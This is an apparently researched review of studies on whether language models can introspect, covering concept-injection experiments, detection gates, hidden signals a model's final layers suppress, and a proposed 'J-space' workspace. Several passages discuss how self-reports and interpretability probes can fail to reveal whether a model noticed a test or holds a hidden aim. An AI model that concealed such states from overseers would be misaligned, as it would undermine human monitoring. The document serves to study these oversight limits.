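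Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts at many layers and strengths, for a total of 61,575 injection trials on Qwen alone. When only coherent replies were counted, Qwen claimed to detect an injection on up to 54% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama on up to 32%, but neither named the right concept on more than 14%.

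Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect an anomaly without identifying the concept, and then guess.

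Three more experiments suggest that the model first decides that it has detected something, and that the continuing injection then sometimes helps it find the right word. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok." with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. At one layer, this clue raised the rate at which Qwen correctly named the concept from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply. Detection barely changed, but at the later layers Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. The third found that wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, and right ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

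On this account, when a model replies "Yes, I detect a thought about apples", the injection caused the "yes", but "apples" is a confabulation stated in the same tone. Even in the trials Lindsey counted as successes, only the detection and the concept's name have been checked, so Opus 4.1 may have been embellishing when it called an injected thought "overly intense".

### Introspection or confusion?

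Victor Godet's *Introspection or confusion?* (2025) raises a harder objection to trusting the "yes". As Macar and colleagues summarise it, injection may disrupt a model in a way that shifts its answers from a firm "no" towards "yes". In one Mistral model, injection shifted the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as the answer to the question about injected thoughts.

Opus 4.1 showed no such drift on Lindsey's unrelated questions, but Lederman and Mahowald show that easy questions are too weak a control. They found little drift on ordinary factual questions, with one exception: when asked whether it has a special interest in fruits, Qwen said yes on 22.7% of injection trials. They then kept the wording of the injection prompt but made the claim absurd. At a layer and strength where detection was high, Qwen said yes 29% of the time when asked if it felt that it had hands, and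 16.3% when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it reported injections into *another* model, about which it had no evidence, as often as injections into itself.

So confusion accounts for a good part of the "yes" answers, at least in Qwen. At the best layers, Qwen still said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts than in any of these controls. Lederman and Mahowald first took the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of direct access. They later lost confidence in that interpretation because the prompt about the other model was much longer, and long prompts about Qwen itself also produced low rates of "yes". With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often remained.

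A better reply is to ask a question that a model couldn't answer correctly just because it was confused. Godet later found that a model could do better than chance on a detection task with no "yes" or "no" answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) develops such a task, in which researchers inject a concept at one of ten token positions and ask the model which one. A general tendency to agree doesn't help a model choose between the positions. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and all three models tested did better than that, even when the position labels were shuffled. When the researchers instead placed the concept word itself at the position and injected nothing, accuracy stayed low, so the models were not just looking for an odd word.

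### How detection works inside one model

Macar and colleagues also looked for the mechanism, mostly in Google's 62-layer Gemma3-27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and traced the effects using *features*, which are directions that a separate tool extracts from the network's computations. Features often have a recognisable meaning.

They describe two stages:

1. In the layers just after the injection, very many features respond to the disturbance, and each responds more strongly as the injection grows. Some relate to the concept (geological terms for "granite", for example) and others are generic. Macar and colleagues call them *evidence carriers*. Each contributes a little.
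2. From layer 45 onwards, a smaller group of *gate* features promotes the answer "No". The main gate is most active when nobody has injected anything. The evidence carriers turn it down, which lets the model say yes.

To test the gates, Macar and colleagues ran the model with an injection but set the top 200 gates back to the values they take without one. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied gate values from an injected run into a run with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates reduced naming less. When they started the model's reply with a claim of detection, it named the concept 46.2% of the time with the gates reset, down from 57.7%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between noticing and naming, although the two studies used different models.

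The mechanism also bears on the charge of confusion. For 23.3% of the pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detects, pushing the model from concept A towards concept B triggered a detection, and so did pushing it the opposite way. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", at most one of the two pushes could have worked. Resetting the features that most directly promote "yes" also left detection about the same.

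Although the mechanism is content-agnostic, it is more sensitive to some concepts than others. At the layer and strength that worked best overall, Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. It always detected "garlic" and never detected "irony" or "silk". Opus 4.1, by contrast, was best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The concepts that are easiest to detect therefore differ between models, so the ones a model misses can't be used to predict which ones another will miss.

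### What post-training contributes

Base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, fail the test. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Lindsey found much the same in base versions of Claude.

OLMo-3.1-32B is an open model whose developers publish a copy from each training stage, so researchers can see where the change happens. After *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates example answers, it still raised false alarms at a high rate. They almost vanished at the next stage, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Macar and colleagues repeated DPO with variations and found that the contrast within each pair was essential. Training on the better answers alone didn't work, and neither did randomly relabelling which answer was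 better. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, since general, multilingual and coding examples each worked on their own. None of this training was meant to teach introspection, and Macar and colleagues don't know why the contrast has this effect.

Post-training seems to build the gates, which make "no" the default answer and "yes" informative, but also to teach models to deny having inner states. Macar and colleagues weakened the second effect by removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse harmful requests. At a moderate injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials on which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model specifically for detection can raise the rate further, but this edit taught the model nothing new about injection, so the model already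 had the information and was mostly not reporting it.

### When the text denies what the layers show

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They fixed the wording of a conversation's first turn in advance, injected a concept only while the model processed that turn, and asked about it in the next turn. Because the wording was fixed, the model could not learn about the injection from its own text. The only trace of the injection was in the *cache*, the stored results for earlier tokens that a model uses when it processes later ones.

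When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model plainly whether a concept had been injected, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so its replies suggested that it had detected nothing. When they applied the logit lens layer by layer, however, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three of the 64 layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their larger models, whose middle layers favoured "yes" far more on trials where the models denied an injection than on control trials.

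The prompt determined how much of this signal reached the output. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised the rate of "yes" answers after an injection to 39.9%, with 0.8% false alarms. But the best accuracy in the study, 84%, came from a vaguely worded question preceded by meaningless filler text. Wrongly telling the model that the researchers had retrained it worked about as well as correctly describing an injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Given these results, the models do not seem to understand what has happened to them.

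Godet's worry applies here too. Answers to clear factual questions barely changed after an injection, but answers to questions that the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. The largest shift on the injection question was 39.1 points, but under several prompts the answers to error-prone questions shifted more than the answers to the injection question.

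Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider naming the concept stronger evidence. Given a list of nine concepts, the model often picked the right one. It did so 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", though never for "cats" or "bread". Random disturbance could not produce this pattern. Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept survives in the cache, but they doubt that the model recognises it as the injected thought. After processing an injection of "death", the model may be more likely to pick that word from any list.

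The hidden signal makes negative results harder to interpret. Wang and Reid's Qwen model, for instance, did not report injected concepts, but it may have either failed to detect them or detected them and answered no. Whether the second case is a failure of candour depends on what counts as access. If the last layers remove the information under some phrasings of the question but not others, it isn't obvious that the model has access to it, even though the information is present in earlier layers.

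### The workspace version

The experiments so far injected whole concept vectors, most of which lie outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues adapted the protocol to find out which part the model reports. They write the start of the model's reply, a claim to have detected a thought, and then check which word the model would say next. This tests only whether the model can name the concept, not whether it can detect it.

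The experimenters injected the concept only over the user's message, not over the reply, which answers part of the bypassing worry. When they injected the J-lens vector for "lightning", the model said the word only at the point in its reply where the name belonged. If the injection had simply made the model more likely to say "lightning", the word would have appeared earlier. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials.

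The researchers then split ordinary concept vectors into a small J-space component and a large remainder. The J-space component produced reports nearly as often as a pure J-lens vector did. The remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength, and almost none under clamping.

Researchers inject the concept during the user's message and the model reports it in its reply, so something has to carry it between token positions. The attention heads that copy J-space contents most faithfully seem to do much of this. Disabling the top 1% of these heads cut the rate at which the model reported the injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers did not reduce it. The drop was not due to a general breakdown, since disabling the top heads changed the model's top prediction on ordinary text at only 5% of positions. Gurnee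 and colleagues chose these heads for how well they copy J-lens vectors, so it is unsurprising that they carry an injected one, but the result also shows that the report depends on an internal connection from the earlier content to the later words.

### The elephant

In the most instructive trial of this version, Gurnee and colleagues injected nothing. They started the model's reply with a claim to have detected an injected thought, and its most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" among its top readings while the model was still processing the question, at the comma after "If so". Without that reading, the answer would ordinarily be classed as a confabulation.

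This coincidence led them to inject other concepts over the user's message, and the model then named those concepts instead. So the answer "elephant" probably comes from the model's workspace, and it correctly reports what was active there. But it is a false answer to the question, because nobody had injected that concept and the model was wrong about where it came from.

A test that only checks whether changing the state changes the report can easily miss this kind of mistake, and it would miss the one in the elephant example. The mistake also shows how a leading question can turn a true report into a false one. A model can give the same word, based on the same internal state, in answer to "Which concept is active?" and "Which concept did I inject?", but that word is correct only for the first question.

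The evidence doesn't support the same explanation for Qwen's guesses of "apple." When Lederman and Mahowald ran the prompt without an injection, the logit lens never gave "apple" a probability above 0.014% at any layer. "Apple" is a sort of default word for Qwen, which gives it a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word." But Llama gives it only 0.01% and still guesses "apple." "Confabulation" remains the better description until someone finds the concept in the workspace before the guess.

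### What a "yes" is worth

Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its hit rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate from none observed to 7.3%. The modified version looks much better in an experiment where half the trials contain an injection, because it catches far more injections and about 90% of its yeses are right.

Now suppose that someone uses it to look for a state that is present in 1% of conversations. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the state is present after a "yes":

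P(state | yes) = (0.01 × 0.638) / (0.01 × 0.638 + 0.99 × 0.073) ≈ 0.08

In 10,000 conversations, the state would be present in 100. The reporter would output yes in about 64 of those and in about 723 of the 9,900 without the state, so about 8% of its yes answers would be correct.

The cautious reporter would escape this problem if its false-alarm rate were zero, because every "yes" would then be right, but a finite test can't establish that. If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent control trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For Lindsey's 100 control trials, that chance is above 5% for any rate below about 3%. Lederman and Mahowald also saw no false alarms in 30 control trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama, which by the same standard is consistent with rates of up to about 10% and 6%. If ordinary Gemma's record of no false alarms came from 100 trials, its false-alarm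 rate could be 3%, and then fewer than 4% of its yeses would be right.

| | Cautious reporter | Eager reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes when the state is present | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Says yes when it is absent | 0% observed; up to 3% if tested 100 times | 7.3% |
| Chance of the state after "yes" | between 4% and 100% | 8% |
| Chance of the state after "no" | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The cautious reporter's "yes" is more likely right than wrong only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.11%. Being confident of that would take about 2,750 control trials without a false alarm, and the result would apply only to prompts like those tested. Macar and colleagues measured their 0% false-alarm rate on trials numbered 1 to 10, and found that calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably makes Gemma report a thought about apples.

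A "no" from the cautious reporter lowers the chance that the state is present only from 1% to about 0.9%, because that model answers "no" to almost everything. A "no" from the eager reporter is more informative and lowers the chance to 0.4%. This matters for safety, where the reassuring answer is usually "no". If a model would deny having noticed a test or having a hidden aim even when it had, its denial gives almost no information.

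### From injected states to natural ones

These calculations use hit rates from injected concepts, and there is no good reason to think that natural states have the same rates. Experimenters choose the layer and strength that work best for an injection, but nobody chooses the strength of a suspicion or intention that arises during a conversation.

Besides differing in strength, injected concepts fit their context less well than concepts that arise from the prompt. An injected "bread" is detectable because it doesn't belong, and Lindsey's best guess at the mechanism is some form of anomaly detection. But if a model suspects a test because the prompt looks like one, the suspicion fits the context, so the evidence carriers and gates might have nothing to respond to. Gemma's failures hint at this. After an injection of "irony", it denied detecting a thought, then compared itself to a character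 in a philosophical joke. The concept had influenced the reply, apparently without seeming out of place.

States that arise without injection might also be easier to report in some ways. People would ordinarily ask a model what a thought is, not whether it is foreign, and naming a thought doesn't require detecting an anomaly. Sonnet 4.5 named the sport it had chosen without any injection. Lindsey's test with the planted word also comes close to ordinary use, because telling its own words from someone else's is useful for a chat model. Still, these tests involve single words, and Lindsey leaves open whether models can report on representations of whole propositions, preferences or behavioral tendencies, which are what people most want to ask about.

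Concept injection makes a model's self-reports easier to score because researchers know which concept they injected. To score a report about a state they didn't inject, they need another way to identify that state.

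## What the workspace leaves out of a report

Researchers can identify a state without injecting it if the model's behaviour reveals it. A model that continues a Spanish story in fluent Spanish represents the language internally, whatever it reports. Researchers can then change the J-space's copy of that information and check whether the behaviour changes along with the report. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Sonnet 4.5, and in some tasks only the report changed.

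### Saying French while writing Spanish

They used eight short prose passages, each in a language that is obvious from the text but never named. At the tokens of the question about each passage, they swapped the J-lens vector for the true language with the vector for another. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped Spanish for French:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
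|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. The model still detected it, although its J-space now labelled the surrounding text French too. Across the eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed to match the swap on almost every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed.

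The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in every task, including the two in which changing it made no difference. So a concept can be active in the workspace, and available for a report, without causing what the model is doing. Suppose someone asks the model why it continued in Spanish, and it answers that the passage was in Spanish. That is true of the passage and may well come from the active concept, but that concept is not what kept the prose Spanish. Editing the concept would change the explanation, which would make the explanation look grounded even though it named the wrong cause.

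Dehaene and Naccache point to a similar split in people. Some visual illusions change what people see and say they see, but not necessarily how they move their hands.

The swap covered only the question, which weakens the experiment. The passage's tokens kept their original activations, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on them, and perhaps on the concept "Spanish" in the J-space there. An experiment on line breaks avoids this problem because the researchers edited every position.

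### Counting without a number

A model needs a rough estimate of line length to continue a text with fixed-width lines. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such texts, each with three instructions given separately: continue the text, say how many characters a line contained, or give only the first letter of that number.

In one example, the model continued the text and broke the line at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt. Swapping every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the count, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions and the model answered "46", which the same swap changed to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the lens showed numbers at even more positions, although the model never had to write one. The model answered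 "F", and the swap changed this to "S".

The first-letter question shows that numbers appear in the J-space when the model needs the count for a further step, even if it isn't about to say a number. Swapping the number didn't move the line break, but this is weaker evidence because there was hardly any number in the J-space to swap. That near-absence is more important, because it implies that the model must track line length in some other form. The model then turns this into a nameable number when a task calls for one.

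### What a question adds

The line-width results mean that a question can add something to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues tested this more directly by showing the model the same passage after two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, which required using some property of the text, and the other asked it to name that property.

One passage called for an adjective next. When asked for the next word, the model gave a correct answer, "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the lens readings. When asked which part of speech was coming, it answered "adjective", and the word appeared in the readings at three positions within the passage. Similarly, the model used the past tense correctly under both questions, but "past" entered the J-space only when the question was about when the events took place. Four more examples, on dialect, register, tone and grammatical number,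 showed the same pattern. In the dialect example, the model continued a British passage with "colour" while its J-space held little or no sign of a label for the dialect.

In these experiments the question came first, so it could affect how the model read the passage. In an ordinary conversation, people usually ask a model to explain itself afterwards. The question can't change the earlier activations then, because a standard language model reads from left to right and never revises what it computed at earlier tokens. But the model can use those activations, or the text itself, to form the label "past tense" for the first time while answering. It would then be right to say "The passage is in the past tense", but wrong to say "I was thinking about the past tense as I read" if that means the label was in the workspace during reading.

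In the line-width case, the report "I was keeping the lines to about 46 characters" would be correct about the length and about its influence on the model's behaviour. It would be wrong only if it meant that the model had the number 46 in mind. That error may not matter to someone who wants to know what caused the behaviour, but it should matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model was considering at the time, such as whether it had a test in mind.

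Mentioning a concept in the prompt can be enough to put it in the J-space. In one version of their sentence-copying test, Gurnee and colleagues mentioned a concept without telling the model to think about it. When the concept was an item from a category or the result of a sum, it appeared in the J-space on most trials, nearly as often as when the model was told to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but telling it that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence.

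A question such as "Did you suspect that this was a test?" might therefore be enough to put "test" in the J-space. If the model then says yes, its answer may come from the question and not from an earlier suspicion. Researchers with access to the model can check this by reading its activations from before the question, which a user who sees only the conversation can't do.

The label can even contradict what the model has registered. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" became much more active in the J-space. They also built a probe that distinguished real Python from other code, and removed the probe's J-space component so that it measured only the rest of the activation. Real Python code moved this probe, but the instruction hardly did. Across four such properties, with 24 texts for each, instructions typically raised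 the J-space label's activity by several standard deviations and left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

### Which abilities survive without the J-space

Swaps test one piece of information at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space's strongest contents to see how much of the model's general ability depends on it. At each token position, in a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and deleted the activation's component along each. They left alone the vectors for any of the ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, because they wanted to disrupt silent reasoning without preventing the model from saying its answer. Light, medium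 and heavy versions of the intervention covered different ranges of layers.

The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. On ordinary text, the model's predictions at most positions changed much less, and it stayed fluent. The predictions that went wrong had often depended on an unstated fact about the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space contents, the model predicted something plausible but generic.

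The researchers then ran fourteen tasks. Five came through even heavy ablation with scores at or near normal:

- multiple-choice exam questions
- picking the odd one out
- finding an answer in a supplied text
- judging whether a text is positive or negative
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Seven others fell well below the level of an undamaged Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:

- decoding a Caesar cipher
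- completing analogies
- summarising
- answering trivia questions
- answering multi-step questions
- translating
- writing sonnets

The remaining two tasks used the same school maths problems. Under ablation, the model did much better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the written steps store intermediate results in place of the J-space. A model that answers directly has to hold those results internally, where the ablation can remove them. If it writes down an intermediate result such as "21", it can read the number back from the text. The written steps also show a human reader results that the answer probably used, although they can leave out other causes.

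Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as shallow classification, comparison or recall, and the others as generation that relies on inferred content. This doesn't explain why trivia questions collapsed but exam questions didn't, since both call for recalled facts. A simpler description also fits the results. In all five surviving tasks, the model picks from options or labels, or copies words it can already see, while in the seven that collapsed, it has to come up with its own words. J-lens vectors are directions that make a model say particular words, so removing them might damage word production more than reasoning. Sparing the ten most likely next tokens protects the next word but not one the model is planning for later.

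The collapse on two-step questions is better evidence about reasoning, since the earlier swaps showed that the model uses the unspoken step. Dehaene and Naccache also mention a preliminary result that goes beyond word production. The researchers gave the model sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river". Ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

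Even for a single concept, the J-space matters for some uses and not others. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but it raised the failure rate about fivefold when the model was supposed to name a different country. So correctly naming a concept doesn't show that the concept was in the early workspace layers, where it could have helped the model hold back an answer.

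People often ask models to justify the kinds of judgement that survive the removal of J-space contents. If a model can still classify a review as negative without its strongest J-space contents, it didn't need them for that task. An intact model may still use those contents to explain its answer, as it might use "Spanish" for the Spanish passage. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also warn that a harmful behaviour might stop passing through it if training reinforced that behaviour enough.

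### The value and the method

A model can use its workspace to report a value more easily than to report how it got that value. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic researchers published in March 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough total with a separately computed last digit, but it described carrying the 1. Haiku is much older than the models in the J-space experiments.

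Gurnee and colleagues later used the J-lens to examine some features involved in two-digit addition. One of them, which becomes active when a sum ends in 95, shows how a network can combine an exact last digit with an approximate value. The feature responds to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and only numbers ending in 95 meet both conditions. Its output promotes numbers ending in 95 and suppresses competing ones.

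The model doesn't carry a 1 at any point in this process. The rule "combine the last digit with the rough size" is built into the feature's connections, so the model doesn't need to represent it in its activations. A model computes with its weights but doesn't receive them as input. If its activations don't describe the method either, it can base its report only on the text and the human explanations it learned from.

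A longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, shows which parts of a calculation a report could draw on. In Opus 4.5, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues replaced intermediate values to test whether the model used them. Replacing 42 with 63 pushed the answer towards 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The model therefore did further arithmetic on each value, so "I got 21 first" would correctly describe a value it used.

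In the first addition, however, swapping 4 or 17 for another number in the J-space had almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems to have added them outside it. If someone asked the model how it had worked out 4 + 17, it would have little in the J-space to draw on.

Multiplication is an exception to this division between values and methods. The lens showed "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). The model had represented the operation as a concept, so the report "I doubled it" could be as well grounded as "I got 21". A model may therefore be able to report a step of its method if it both represents and performs that step.

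These tests changed the model's answers, but the model didn't have to report the intermediate values. A correct report of "21" would prove little, because the model could add 4 and 17 again when asked. A better test would swap 21 for 63 during the calculation, then remove the swap and ask what the first step had given. An answer of 63 would suggest that the model was reporting the value it had used, while 21 would suggest that it had recalculated.

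Even in this example, most of the calculation remains unnamed. Gurnee and colleagues traced how J-lens vectors influence one another and the answer, and found that most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the activation outside the J-space.

### Outside the J-space, or outside the workspace?

Because the J-lens is limited to single tokens, what looks like processing outside the workspace may be workspace content that the lens can't see.

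Gurnee and colleagues show that the J-lens can fail to find a whole word that the model is using. They built a second tool, the *template lens*, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the point where the word would come next, then computed a template from how that average differed from the averages for other words. On a question whose unspoken step was photosynthesis, the J-lens found only the fragment "phot", while the template lens found the whole word. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names could not produce this change.

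Across 126 questions, the J-lens found far fewer of the unspoken concepts as their names got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The template lens has faults too, such as sometimes showing the final answer too early, but its results show that a model can reason with contents that the J-lens misses.

Whether a model can report an injected concept can depend on whether the injected vector lies inside the J-space. In *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, a LessWrong post published shortly after the J-space paper, Pranav Viswanath split concept vectors for Llama-3.3-70B into a J-space part and a remainder. He injected each part at the same size and asked the model what it noticed. The model named the concept on 80% of trials with the J-space part and never with the remainder, although the remainder contained 70% of the original vector's energy.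 A natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe activations in plain English, named the concept from either part every time.

But Viswanath arrived at this split after an earlier one had given the opposite result. He kept a chosen number of the strongest directions in the averaged Jacobian, instead of the sparse sums that define the J-space, and counted everything else as the remainder. With 200 directions and sixteen concepts, the model named the concept about half the time from the remainder and never from the J-space part. He then tried other numbers and settled on 2,000, which separated the two parts most cleanly. Along the way he stopped using the probability of "yes" as his measure, because random directions had scored higher than real concepts.

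On neutral text, the remainder also raised the log-probability of the concept's own word by an average of at least 13.7 nats, which multiplies the word's probability by nearly a million. An effect this large suggests that the remainder may still contain some J-lens directions, or that the injection may be too strong for the lens's linear average to describe. The post shows that Llama, like Claude, can fail to name a concept that strongly affects its output, but it doesn't show where the workspace ends.

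The single-token limit also weakens the ablation results, because the tasks the model could still do may rely on workspace contents with no one-word name. It also weakens the null result for 4 and 17, since the number vectors may not match how the model represents numbers. Gurnee and colleagues also found that most features outside the J-space track details such as the loop variable in a countdown or the first digit of a page range in a citation. Few of these details have one-word names, so the lens would miss them whether or not they were in the workspace.

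The lens's limited vocabulary is less of a problem for the experiments on tense and programming languages, because the lens can name both "past" and "Python". More importantly, the representations outside the J-space barely responded when the researchers told the model to imagine a different property. Responding to instructions is one of the defining features of a workspace, so these representations seem to lie outside it whether or not the lens can name them.

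In the Spanish result, the model said "French" even though its prose stayed in Spanish, so whatever controlled its writing did not correct its report. This holds even if the prose stayed in Spanish because the model's workspace contains a richer representation of Spanish that the lens can't see.

### Facts that questions don't reach

The example of adding 36 and 59 doesn't depend on the J-lens, and neither does *Slot Machines*, a study by Bogdan and Lindsey (2026). They had Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters, each of which implied a trait such as patience or ambition, and trained a probe to recover the traits from activations at the ends of sentences. While the model read about one character, the probe could recover both that character's trait and the previous character's. The model stored the two in largely separate directions, so its representations of "this character is patient"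 and "the previous character is patient" were quite different.

To answer direct questions, such as whether anyone in a story is tall or which character is tall, the model used only the information at the tokens that described that character. A probe could also read the answer from a copy stored at the next character's tokens, but the model didn't use that copy for these questions. It used the copy for other tasks, such as working out who came after Alice or whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

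This usually does no harm, because the model can find the same fact in the form that questions use. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for sentences where the model can't do this. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the word "food" completes two statements at once, so the model has to attach it to both people at the same point. The open-weight models they tested scored near chance on questions about such sentences, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer the questions, which suggests that newer models can use information that older ones stored but couldn't use.

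This makes it harder to judge whether a model is being candid. If a probe finds information that a model denied having, the model wasn't necessarily hiding it. The probe may be reading a copy that the model can't use to answer questions. To show that the model withheld something, researchers would also need evidence that the information was in a form the model could report.

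## Checking self-reports against behaviour and measured states

Researchers who study states they did not inject usually measure them through the model's choices or with a probe on its activations. This lets them study things that concept injection hardly reaches, such as preferences, moods and reasons. But a report can match the measurement without being caused by the state. For example, a model that says it feels happy during a cheerful conversation may only be describing the conversation.

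### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict answers they had not given, such as whether their response to a prompt would favour the short-term or the long-term option. The researchers trained one model on examples of such questions about itself, then trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same record. If both predicted it equally well, the first model would have no information about itself that the second couldn't learn from the record. They used this method to measure Llama 3 70B's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour.

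They also trained a model to behave differently, and its predictions of its own behaviour changed to match. That is some evidence of grounding, because changing the model changed the report. But the method worked only on simple tasks that were similar enough to the training examples.

The result also covers only what a model would answer, not why. Binder and colleagues and Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025, *Self-Interpretability*) both acknowledge that a model could succeed by *self-simulation*, in which it silently works out its answer and then picks out the feature the question asks about. Sonnet 4.5 did something like this when it gave the first letter of a character count that it never wrote down. Self-prediction therefore fits the idea of a workspace that holds an unspoken result for further use, but it is not evidence that a model can report how it reached that result.

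In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald looked for the same kind of advantage in 21 open models, without training them first. They tested the models on grammar and word prediction. A model that knows the grammar should give "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better. If the model were introspecting, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The models did well by both measures, but their answers showed no such advantage.

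This doesn't contradict *Looking Inward*, because the studies differ in more than the training. Comparing near-identical models is a much harder test than comparing Llama with GPT-4o, because each model has less information about itself that the other lacks. The reports also concern different things. A model can hold a one-word answer in its workspace, but it has no obvious use for a nameable representation of how probable a whole sentence is. The temperature tests by Song, Lederman and colleagues concerned something even less accessible. Software applies the temperature setting after the network has computed its scores, so the network could infer the setting only from the text it had already produced.

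### Reporting what drives a decision

Plunkett and colleagues tried to get closer to the reasons behind a choice. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the preferences of 100 imaginary decision-makers, each of whom chose between options with five attributes. "Macbeth" chose between condos, for example, and "Thor" between refrigerators. The researchers drew a weight *w* between −100 and +100 at random for each attribute, and the decision-maker preferred the option with the higher score:

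score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄ + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is the option's value on one attribute, rescaled so that floor area and ceiling height are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these attributes. A condo with values of 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area scores 52, and one with 0.2 and 0.1 scores 12, so he chooses the first.

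The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them the weights the decision-maker gave each attribute. The models then made 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a decision and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These conversations included no earlier choices from which the models could infer their preferences.

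| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The original model's guesses and learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights and weights in use, for decisions without preference training | 0.46 | 0.40 |

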